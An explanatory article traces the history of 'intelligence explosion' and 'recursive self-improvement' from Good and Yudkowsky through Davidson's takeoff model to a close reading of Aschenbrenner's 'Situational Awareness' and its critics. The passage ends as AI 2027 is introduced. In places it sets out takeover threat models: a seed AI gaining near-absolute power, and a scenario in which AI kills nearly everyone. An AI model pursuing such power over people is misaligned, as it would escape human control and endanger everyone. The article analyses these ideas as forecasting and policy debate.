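# The return of "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement" to mainstream discussion of AI, 2024–2025

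## What do the two terms mean, and where do they come from?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI so fast that its capabilities far exceed the human level. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process that would drive it, in which AI helps build better AI, which is then better at building the next. The first term goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, and the second to the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky around 2001. For most of the time since, both appeared mainly in futurist books, the work of a few philosophers and a handful of internet forums. In 2024 and 2025 they spread to widely read essays, company announcements and government documents.

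### Good's argument

Good worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, and afterwards on the design of early computers. Turing remarked in 1951 that thinking machines, once started, would soon outstrip people, and Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, dates Good's own first version of the idea to 1959. The version that everyone quotes came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, and reasoned from there:

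1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so by definition this machine does it better than any human designer.
3. The machine can therefore design a machine better than any that people could have designed.
4. The new machine can do the same again, and so on, and the process leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. Good's expectation that the machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" has held up better, since today's leading AI systems are artificial neural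 networks.

Everything up to the better machine follows more or less from the definition. The hard part is the repetition, which Good left implicit, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) points out. Each round must also bring enough improvement to sustain the next. The philosopher David Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis: a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that it can design. If each generation instead gains only half as much as the one before, gains of 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 never add up to more than 20, however many generations follow. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, and most of the later literature, including the economic models of the 2020s, is about whether the gains would stay large enough to sustain it.

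Good assumed a machine that beats humans at every intellectual activity, which is more than the argument needs. To start the loop, a machine only has to be good at AI research, and it could be mediocre at everything else. Recent versions of the argument mostly start from this weaker assumption.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

When a chatbot drafts an answer, checks it and corrects a mistake, it improves only that answer. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it behaves, stay the same. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers on AI systems that improve themselves in some sense, calls this kind of work "bounded self-refinement" because a fixed outside standard determines what counts as better. It reserves the term open-ended recursive self-improvement for systems that also change the criteria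 or the machinery of improvement. Nearly all the papers surveyed are about the bounded kind.

A system can work on itself without recursion, as an older example shows. An optimizing compiler translates programs into machine code and makes them run faster. When it compiles its own source code, the result is a faster compiler. Compiling the same source code again with the faster compiler brings no further gain, because it applies the same optimizations. The compiler runs faster but is no better at improving programs, so it doesn't meet Yudkowsky's definition of recursive self-improvement. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he meant an improvement in the system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance on some task.

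Suppose an AI system finds a better way to train AI systems, and a company uses it to train the successor. This completes one cycle of recursive self-improvement only if the successor is also better at finding training methods. In 2022 researchers used AI to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, the basic operation in training neural networks, and Ord lists this among the early, minor examples of AI automating AI research. More efficient multiplication helps whoever trains the next model, but it does not by itself make that model better at inventing algorithms. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states more generally that what one cycle produces has to add to the capacity for further improvement, and that AI doing a growing share of the work does not show that it does.

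The word "self" is just as ambiguous. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) counts a loop as self-improvement only if it changes the system that runs the loop, meaning its weights, its memory, the software around it or the component that proposes changes. Ord uses the term much more broadly, to include building an entirely new AI system, cases where humans still do almost all of the work, and cases where the gains soon taper off. A company whose engineers use this year's model to help write the code for next year's is already practising RSI in Ord's sense, but not if RSI means a program that redesigns itself unaided. People have used the term in both ways since 2024, often without saying which they mean.

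Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are levels of ability. AGI can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled human. Superintelligence is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and is roughly what Good meant by an ultraintelligent machine. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. People call it fast or hard if it takes months or less, and slow if it takes years or more. FOOM is forum slang for a very fast takeoff by a single AI system. RSI is a mechanism and does not guarantee any of these outcomes, since it might speed up AI progress only slightly. Human researchers with enough chips could also, in principle, take AI from human level to superintelligence with little help from RSI.

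"Singularity" is the loosest of these terms. In mathematics, it can mean a point at which a quantity grows without limit in a finite time. Ord uses the word in that sense, and doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI system to reach infinity. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularized the term, used it for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence and the unpredictable world that would follow. Others apply it to any drastic acceleration of technology or the economy. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, objected to mixing up this last sense with Good's idea. He gave the example of an economy run by software copies of human brains, which might double in size every few months without containing any mind smarter than a human.

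### One system racing ahead, or many improving together

Yudkowsky turned Good's argument into a research programme at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described a "seed AI", a single system designed to improve itself that becomes superintelligent about as quickly as physics allows. Yudkowsky considered this "ultrarapid takeoff" both the most likely course of events and the most dangerous. The first such system could have almost absolute physical power, so its makers would have to get its goals right beforehand.

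The economist Robin Hanson did not believe in the single-system scenario, and he and Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. MIRI published the posts five years later as an e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson expected machine intelligence to shorten the doubling time of the world economy to between a month and a year. But he found it hard to believe that a program could go from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week, while the rest of the world was still reacting.

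Hanson's main example was an imaginary company called UberTool. It picks tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge when it can take over most industries. Most investors would dismiss such a plan, but Hanson argued that Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, came close to trying it. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools, and led a skilled team that demonstrated video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson explained that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. Ideas also spread to competitors, and the more competitors can learn about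 each other's work, the smaller the leader's advantage.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was missing its most important part. Evolution produced brains and brains produced science, but people never used science to redesign the brain. Each invention made further inventions easier, while the brain doing the inventing stayed the same. An AI that could rewrite itself would also be improving the inventor, so past growth rates would be a poor guide to its progress. Yudkowsky predicted that self-improvement would get nowhere below some threshold of ability, and that above it the AI would go "FOOM", his term for very rapid self-improvement.

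Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about two questions. The first was whether progress in AI comes from a few deep ideas that a small team could hold or from a great many shallow ones. The second was whether AI that used its improvements to improve itself further would speed up progress modestly or enormously. They did not disagree about whether machines could become very intelligent. Hanson argued from history, which contains no case of what Yudkowsky was describing. Hanson took that absence as a reason for doubt, while Yudkowsky thought it meant that history could not settle the question. The debate ended without agreement.

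Yudkowsky returned to the second question in 2013, framing it as a problem about returns on investment. If an AI puts its mental work into improving its own mind, how much additional mental work does it get back? He compared this to the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago in 1942. Such a reaction grows by itself if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies away if it leads to fewer. Enrico Fermi's team raised the number to 1.0006, and the activity doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The growth was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons were delayed. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the activity would have doubled every tenth of a second.

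Yudkowsky sketched three futures on this pattern:

- **Fizzle.** Each further gain in ability costs exponentially more effort, and self-improvement peters out.
- **Combustion.** AI takes over more and more of the world's mental work and growth speeds up gradually, without any one system pulling away. This was roughly Hanson's view.
- **Explosion.** An AI reinvests its gains with high returns and short delays, by rewriting its software or getting hold of more computers, and leaves everyone else behind.

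Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion was the more likely outcome. He argued that evolution did not need exponentially more time for each step from early hominids to modern humans, so intelligence cannot be very hard to increase. In a footnote, he called this reasoning "incredibly oversimplified". He also said that his comparison with a nuclear pile was an illustration and proved nothing about AI. In the report, he called for formal models that evidence could contradict, because hardly any existed. A 2010 review by the researcher Anders Sandberg had found plenty of equations for accelerating growth but a "notable lack" of models for an intelligence explosion.

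### Earlier waves of attention

The idea also spread outside the forums. Vinge's 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Good and was widely shared online. In it, Vinge predicted that humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated long-run trends in computing to predict human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045. An annual Singularity Summit ran from 2006 to 2012.

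The third wave followed *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom made the speed of takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, central to the discussion, and it has remained so. In his terms, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The speed matters because it determines how much time people have to respond. Institutions can adapt during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one people have to rely on preparations they have already made, and the first project to reach superintelligence may have no rival. A takeoff of five years, moderate for Bostrom, is now considered slow. Besides self-improving software, Bostrom described other routes to superintelligence, which *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) lists as brain emulation, biological enhancement and brain-computer interfaces.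 The book made Bostrom a public figure, and in November 2015 the *New Yorker* ran a long profile of him, "The Doomsday Invention" (Khatchadourian, 2015).

"Return" fairly describes the rise in public attention in 2024, which was at least the fourth such wave in three decades. It describes AI companies and governments less well, because the idea had never been a big part of their plans.

### Why the idea stayed at the margins, and what changed

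AI researchers were divided over Good's argument. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023 that asked about a version of it: if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In each survey, the median respondent gave the argument a 41 to 60% chance of being broadly correct. In the 2016 survey, 29% of respondents called it likely or quite likely to be correct, and 50% called it unlikely or quite unlikely.

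Even odds of something so drastic probably gave few people a reason to change what they were working on. The question assumed an AI that already did nearly all research, and researchers polled in 2012 and 2013 gave even odds of human-level AI only by a date between 2040 and 2050. There was also little to study. Eurisko, a 1980s program that Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, had stopped making progress. And the best-known scenario, in which a lone program takes over the world within days, seemed like science fiction to many readers. An economist writing for Econlib about the Hanson–Yudkowsky e-book found "obvious reasons to yawn", the first being that observation teaches more about the world than imagination. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) quotes Good and mentions FOOM in connection with "AI Doom" influencers, then moves on with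 the words "Back to Earth".

The evidence about officials is more indirect. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that a Georgetown University research centre held in July 2025. It says the idea that automated AI research could be hugely consequential was widespread at the leading AI companies but "almost unheard of" in many other circles. If that was still true in 2025, policymakers had presumably thought about the idea even less before then.

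Language models, programs that learn to predict text and can then hold conversations and write code, changed the idea of self-improvement. Neither side of the 2008 debate had predicted them. Hanson spoke favorably of Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. Yudkowsky, in Hanson's summary, expected success from "hard math-like" thinking about the design of minds. Much of AI research is programming, and a language model that writes code can do some of it. It can also produce training data and grade the output of other models. It does not understand its own weights, though, and cannot simply rewrite them to make itself smarter. The improvement therefore happens gradually, across a whole company with its staff, models and chips.

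Tom Davidson quantified this version in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), which introduced a draft report for the American funder Open Philanthropy. He started takeoff earlier than Bostrom did, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ended it when AI could automate all of them. He measured the distance between the two points in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. His best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% mark, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), though anything from one to eight orders of magnitude seemed plausible.

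At half an order of magnitude a year, developers would take eight years to cover four orders of magnitude. A fuller model of human investment, which included more of the bottlenecks, lengthened this to about twelve years. Davidson then let the AI systems contribute to research on software and chips, and to the economy that pays for both, and this feedback loop cut the estimate to about five years. When Davidson ran the model many times with different plausible inputs, the median was about three years, with a one-in-ten chance of less than ten months and a one-in-ten chance of more than twelve years. Davidson expected the step from AGI to superintelligence to take less than one further year, since AGI would multiply the effort going into AI software more than tenfold.

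These figures depend on guesses about how hard the last tasks are. The model leaves out delays in deploying new systems and does not treat training data as a separate input. It also assumes that more computing power would have been enough to reach AGI with the ideas of 2020. But it does not require a sudden insight or a program that its makers fail to notice. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander admitted he had called this sort of thing "slow takeoff" and agreed with Davidson that the name misleads. He compared it to the face of Mount Everest, which is also gradual and continuous but which nobody would want to ski down.

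In 2023 this was still a conversation among specialists. Davidson posted the summary on forums and presented the draft to GovAI, a research centre for AI governance. Those thanked for feedback in the Open Philanthropy report include Leopold Aschenbrenner, who published "Situational Awareness" the following year, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027.

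## What did "Situational Awareness" argue?

"Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead" is a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published online on June 4, 2024. He predicted AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards, and he expected the US government to take charge of developing them along the way. Many of the technical ideas were already in Davidson's report and the economics behind it. Aschenbrenner turned them into an argument with specific dates that readers could check by hand.

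Aschenbrenner was 22 at the time. *His Wedding Guests Were Arriving* (Jin, Rudegeair and colleagues, 2026) recounts that he graduated from Columbia University at 19 and worked for the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX before joining OpenAI. There he was on the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to keep AI systems much smarter than people under human control. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his account, repeated in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and the company saw this as leaking sensitive information. He published the essay two months later, while he was starting an investment fund that would bet on AGI, so he had a financial interest in the forecast.

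### Counting the OOMs

The first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, is about effective compute, a measure Davidson had also used that combines computing power with better algorithms. Aschenbrenner counted it in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, so two OOMs are a factor of 100 and half an OOM is a factor of about three. He argued that models improve predictably with each OOM, so anyone who can estimate how many OOMs lie ahead can roughly tell how capable future models will be. He wrote that this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

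Aschenbrenner began with the four years between OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. For computing power, he used estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. For algorithms, he relied mainly on image recognition, where researchers had published enough to show that the computing power needed for a given result fell by about half an order of magnitude a year from 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI had found a similar rate for language models, though that estimate was less certain. He then projected both trends over the next four years.

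| Source of growth | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Long-run trend | Four years after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 0.5 a year | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 OOMs | 0.5 a year | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 1 a year | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |

Aschenbrenner projected a 100,000-fold gain, or five orders of magnitude (OOMs). Four years at the trend rates would give only four OOMs, two from computing power and two from algorithms. The fifth comes from his expectation that computing power would grow by about three OOMs instead of two. He considered two OOMs "very likely", since that would take a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars. Three would take $100 billion or more, and he called that only plausible. The essay's best-known number therefore depends on the less certain of his two investment forecasts.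 However, he was counting to the end of 2027, nearly five years after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and over that period the trend rates alone give close to five OOMs.

If GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading company with five more orders of magnitude could train an equally good model in about a minute. Aschenbrenner compared the models to children to show what a gain of this size would mean for ability. GPT-2, which could barely count to five, was like a preschooler. GPT-3 was like an elementary school pupil, and GPT-4, which beat most high school students on standard exams, was like a smart high schooler. He thought another jump as large would probably lead to models that outperform people with PhDs. He found it "strikingly plausible" that AGI, which he defined as a system that could do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer, would exist by 2027.

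Aschenbrenner was once more sceptical of such dates, because it seemed arbitrary to single out the present decade. He changed his mind when he began to think of the uncertainty in OOMs instead of years. Nobody knows how many OOMs separate GPT-4 from AGI, but he expected the world to get through more than ten in the 2020s and to progress much more slowly after the early 2030s. Much of the current growth can happen only once. Companies have gone from spending a million dollars on a model to planning for a hundred billion, and they cannot repeat that increase without spending more than the whole economy produces. Specializing chips for AI is also a one-time gain. If this growth does not produce AGI, he wrote, AGI might be a long way off.

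### Unhobbling and the data wall

These figures exclude what Aschenbrenner called unhobbling, the removal of limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. Until a couple of years earlier, for example, language models had to answer a hard mathematics problem immediately, without working through it. Letting them write out their reasoning step by step helped as much on such problems as a more than tenfold increase in effective compute. On a set of tasks for AI agents from METR, an organization that tests AI models, GPT-4 scored 5% in its raw form. Further training, tools and software that helped it plan its work raised this to nearly 40%, without a new base model.

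Aschenbrenner expected further gains of this kind to turn chatbots into something like remote employees. Models would learn to use a computer as a person does and take in a company's documents and messages the way a new hire does in the first month. They would also think for much longer. Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and he assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use well were equivalent to a few minutes of thought, and millions of tokens would be equivalent to months. A researcher had found that a program playing the board game Hex could make up for a tenfold cut in training by using about 16 times as much computing power during play. If language models behaved similarly, 10,000 times more thinking might be worth a 1,000-fold increase in training.

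This was one of Aschenbrenner's better predictions. In autumn 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It could produce up to 100,000 tokens. The New Atlantis used Aschenbrenner's rate to convert that into two working days of concentrated thought.

Aschenbrenner's biggest worry about his own forecast was the supply of text. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a huge copy of the web, holds over 100 trillion, but a simple removal of duplicates leaves about 30 trillion, and much of that is spam. Developers can reuse the same text, but the benefit falls to almost nothing after about 16 passes. More computing power would then bring little improvement, a limit people in the field call the data wall. Aschenbrenner accepted that without something new, progress would level off despite the enormous investments, and he saw "a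 very real chance" of this.

Aschenbrenner was optimistic because models learn so inefficiently. A language model in training skims a mathematics textbook once, whereas a student reads a few pages, discusses them, and retries the exercises until the material makes sense. He thought developers could imitate this by having models generate and check their own practice material. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, first learned from human games and became superhuman only after playing millions of games against itself. The comparison is imperfect because most real work, unlike a game of Go, doesn't end in a clear win or loss. Aschenbrenner admitted that finding an equivalent for language models was still an open research problem, and that any results the companies already had were secret. Here he stopped extrapolating from a trend line and relied on researchers to solve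 the problem because they had solved earlier ones.

### A hundred million researchers

The second chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, opens with Good's 1965 passage on the ultraintelligent machine, but describes a much less exotic mechanism than Good's or Yudkowsky's: "Yes, recursive self-improvement, but no sci-fi required". Aschenbrenner argues that AI would only have to take over the job of AI researchers, who read papers, think of ideas, run experiments on a computer and interpret the results, all without robots or laboratories. He adds that some of the field's biggest advances have been quite simple, such as adding a layer's input to its output.

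A company that had trained one automated researcher could run as many copies as its chips allowed. Aschenbrenner estimated the number for 2027 in a footnote:

1. The company has tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, each costing about $1 an hour.
2. At the price OpenAI charged for GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar buys about 33,000 tokens. Thirty million chips would therefore generate about a trillion tokens an hour.
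3. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour. A trillion tokens then corresponds to the thoughts of some 170 million people, which he rounded up to 200 million.
4. Half of the chips are needed for experiments, which leaves 100 million researchers working day and night.

The rate of 100 tokens a minute is a guess based on the speed of a person's inner monologue. Aschenbrenner also assumed that a token from an expert-level model in 2027 would cost no more than one from GPT-4 Turbo did. He supported this by pointing out that GPT-4 had cost about as much at its release as the much weaker GPT-3 had. He said the exact numbers did not matter much, and he was right, because even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the company would still have a million researchers instead of a few hundred. It matters more whether each copy would be as good as a leading human researcher,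 and the second chapter relies entirely on the first for that claim.

He also expected the copies to become faster. A company can run fewer copies at a higher speed, for instance by replacing 125 copies with one that thinks 25 times as fast. It would lose four-fifths of the total output but get each answer sooner. 100 million researchers working at five times human speed could become about a million working at a hundred times human speed. Each copy could also learn whatever any other copy had learned.

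Aschenbrenner argued that automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. Algorithms had been improving by half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, so a decade of progress would bring five OOMs. He assumed that a roughly million-fold increase in research effort would make progress only ten times faster, which he called conservative. If that speedup is spread evenly, each tenfold increase in effort makes progress less than 50% faster. The result would be as large as the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but starting from a system already as good as an expert.

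### Five bottlenecks and a slower schedule

Aschenbrenner made such a cautious assumption because he took several objections seriously. He listed five things that might slow the process down or stop it:

- **Too few chips for experiments.** A million times more researchers would have to share the same machines. He thought they could use the machines at least ten times more effectively.
- **The last tasks to automate.** If AI does 70% of the work, the people doing the remaining 30% hold everything up. He expected this to cost a couple of years.
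- **Limits to better algorithms.** Another five OOMs might be impossible. He doubted it, because current methods are crude and people learn from far less data than models do.
- **Harder ideas.** The field might need all those extra researchers just to keep up its present pace. He agreed that ideas get harder to find, but thought a million-fold increase was far more than enough to compensate.
- **Diminishing returns.** Progress might speed up at first and then fizzle out. He read the evidence as favouring continued acceleration, and thought the initial boost would bring several OOMs in any case.

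Aschenbrenner considered the shortage of chips the most serious of these. His friend James Bradbury had asked him why, if more researchers would speed up progress so much, tens of thousands of academics contribute so little to the best models. Bradbury's answer was that academics lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replied that few of them had worked on language models until recently, and that those who did could not see the companies' accumulated know-how. He added that Google DeepMind reportedly had far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI and did not seem to be discovering better algorithms much faster.

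Aschenbrenner supported the tenfold gain by arguing that researchers can test many ideas on a small scale. The original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was trained on only eight chips in a few days. Colleagues at AI companies also told him that most projects could use three to ten times less computing power if researchers avoided bugs and chose experiments better. These were informed impressions, and no one had measured the effect. The tenfold gain is the most important number in the second chapter, but it has less evidence behind it than anything in the first.

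He answered the objection about diminishing returns with a rough calculation. Over four years, algorithms had become about 100 times more efficient, while the number of people working on them at a leading company had grown perhaps tenfold. If AI does the research, a hundredfold gain in efficiency lets a company run 100 times as many researchers, and at the same ratio it needs only ten times as many for the next hundredfold gain. This is his version of Yudkowsky's nuclear pile, in which each neutron produces more than one new neutron. But the companies also had far more chips for experiments by the end of those four years, and the calculation attributes the whole gain to the researchers. Economists have since examined both objections in more detail.

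Aschenbrenner argued that even if the returns turned out to be lower, a sudden million-fold increase in research effort could bring a large gain without the process sustaining itself. Similarly, a country that raised its spending on science from 1% to 20% of its economy would grow much faster for decades, though not forever. His argument therefore requires less than Good's, in which each machine has to bring enough improvement to keep the series going.

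The simple version of his forecast was AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. He also gave a slower one, which allows for the time it takes to automate the last parts of the job:

| Years | What AI can do | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | Most of an engineer's work, with blind spots elsewhere | 1.5 to 2 times as fast |
| 2027/28 | More than 90% of a researcher's work | 3 times as fast or more |
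| 2028/29 | All of it, followed by superintelligence | 10 times as fast or more |

Aschenbrenner thought an overnight intelligence explosion was implausible. He mainly expected the step from fully automated researchers to vastly superhuman AI to take about a year, though possibly a few years or only months.

### Why he framed it as a national security contest

Aschenbrenner argued that the speed of the intelligence explosion would make superintelligence as much a military matter as a scientific or commercial one. If AI could compress a century of research into less than a decade, he reasoned, a country that reached superintelligence a year or two before its rivals would soon have weapons decades ahead of theirs. In *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail* he compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition led by the United States, with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, defeated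 an Iraqi army of similar size in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of soldiers and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought an early lead in superintelligence could even allow a country to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could be used.

Aschenbrenner expected China to be America's rival. In 2024 Chinese models were no better than those of second-tier American companies, but he believed China could catch up by building faster than the United States and stealing its technology. China had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, and he considered security at American AI companies so poor that Chinese spies could easily take their algorithms. China might also steal a finished automated researcher and use it to start its own intelligence explosion.

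For safety, Aschenbrenner also wanted developers to be able to stop for six months during an intelligence explosion if they no longer understood their systems. He argued that a country with a two-year lead could pause that long, but one with a two-month lead probably couldn't. He thought an international treaty would not hold, because either side could break it and reach superintelligence within months.

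Aschenbrenner concluded in *IV. The Project* that some form of government AGI programme would exist by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site. He found it absurd that a start-up should control such a technology, and asked readers to imagine Uber improvising the atomic bomb. He insisted that he was mainly describing what would happen, and pointed out that Congress had suddenly found trillions of dollars in March 2020, after weeks in which hardly anyone took Covid seriously. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds it odd that Aschenbrenner describes himself as a believer in the private sector and then calls for a huge nationalization a few pages later. Aschenbrenner did write that it need not be literal nationalization, and had in mind something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

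The sharpest criticism of this part came from *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as possible and often worry about AI. It drew on the political scientist Nathan Sears's research on how countries respond to threats to all of humanity. In Sears's cases, governments that treated such a threat as a matter of national survival tended to compete and made the danger worse, as when efforts to put atomic energy under international control failed in the 1940s. Governments did better when they saw a common danger, as with the hole in the ozone layer. By the post's count, the essay used "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. The post argued that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he claimed only to describe, because a government that believes its survival depends on being first will race even without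 a rival.

Aschenbrenner answers this with his argument that a shared sense of danger will not hold a treaty together if breaking it is easy and the reward is permanent dominance. That is a reason to doubt treaties, but it leaves open whether his own framing makes matters worse. The argument also depends heavily on the explosion being fast. If it took a decade, a lead of a few months would matter much less, and governments would have more time to negotiate and check compliance.

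### How readers responded

The essay reached well beyond the forums where people had previously discussed takeoff. Within three weeks of its publication, Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) gave general readers ten takeaways and warned that the essay relied on "lots of speculation and projection". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Aschenbrenner. In September, Aschenbrenner discussed the essay with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson at a Stanford seminar (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Situational Awareness*, 2024). By November, there were lecture slides on it at Rose-Hulman, an engineering college in Indiana. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on whether the United States should build superintelligence as a government programme, links to the essay in its footnotes.

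Some early readers wondered what was new in the essay. A critic in *The AI guys meet national security* called much of it a retelling of the old idea of the technological singularity. This is true of the second chapter's conclusion, but Vinge and Good had no trend lines for algorithmic progress or price per token to calculate with.

*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), published by the law and security website Lawfare, made the most detailed technical critique. It first disputed the comparison of models with schoolchildren. GPT-4 could write a shopping list in iambic pentameter, which few teenagers can, but teenagers do not invent court cases for a legal brief or suggest thickening pizza sauce with glue. Kannegieter argued that models and people are good at such different things that putting them on one scale hides what the models lack. Aschenbrenner had acknowledged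 this unevenness and attributed most of it to hobbling. That explanation makes his claim hard to test, since any failure can count as a sign of hobbling. The comparison is a weak basis for a forecast, but an intelligence explosion requires only that a model can do AI research, whether or not it resembles a person of any age.

Kannegieter also argued that language models could not reason. GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten multiplications right once the numbers had five digits, and the best score on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, was 43%, against an average of 84% for people. Kannegieter warned that high-quality public text might run out around 2028, that copyright lawsuits could take some of it away sooner, and that much expert knowledge, including that of AI researchers, has never been written down. An automated researcher that built on facts it had made up would soon be useless, Kannegieter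 argued, yet Aschenbrenner had used the word "hallucination" only once in 165 pages.

Kannegieter thought these problems were solvable but expected solutions to take more than three years. The 2024 reasoning scores soon went out of date, and models improved by thinking longer and training on problems with checkable answers, much as Aschenbrenner had hoped. The data wall did not stop them. But Kannegieter was right that Aschenbrenner had offered confidence rather than a solution, and that headlines such as "the free world's very survival" fit poorly with his admission of large error bars. Kannegieter worried that officials who believed in an imminent and decisive race could justify almost anything, as their predecessors had during the Cold War.

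The New Atlantis was more sympathetic in early 2025. It presented the argument as straightforward and possibly wrong, but recommended preparing for what it predicted anyway. The main practical obstacles it raised were money and electricity. Aschenbrenner expected the required investment to reach a trillion dollars a year, and the chips would need at least a fifth of current US electricity production. Stargate, the data centre project that President Trump had just announced with OpenAI and other companies, came to roughly a tenth of that investment per year, and the magazine thought another tenfold increase was probably possible. Its deeper objection was that Aschenbrenner, like many computer scientists, had reduced general intelligence to success in exams and programming tasks. But the intelligence explosion may require only success at programming and research, at least in its early stages.

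Others disliked how Aschenbrenner addressed his readers. He wrote that the world would soon "wake up", but that for now perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, had situational awareness. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he was accused of using a conspiracy narrative, in which an enlightened few know the truth and anyone who disagrees is still asleep. The tone does discourage disagreement, although he discusses objections at length in the second chapter. He was also right that insiders and outsiders saw things differently, as the Georgetown workshop confirmed a year later.

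Aschenbrenner's fund made him rich and then, in July 2026, produced one of the largest trading losses in history. It fell from $45 billion to around $10 billion as chip stocks dropped and lenders demanded their money back, according to Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*. The loss came from investing with borrowed money and is weak evidence against his forecasts, several of which have held up well. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a *New Yorker* profile by Stephen Witt that lists four as fulfilled: spending on AI infrastructure that rivals the US defence budget, Chinese spying on AI companies, trouble for traditional software firms, and AI that outperforms people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. None of the four is about the intelligence explosion. In a November 2026 letter to investors, which Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner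 investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*, he still expected superintelligence in 2028, the year given in the essay.

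## What does AI 2027 describe, and how did its authors reach their dates?

Aschenbrenner only outlined how the world would get to superintelligence. In April 2025 a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published a month-by-month scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It follows an imaginary American company whose AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and reach superintelligence that December. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Two of its several research supplements contain the models behind its dates.

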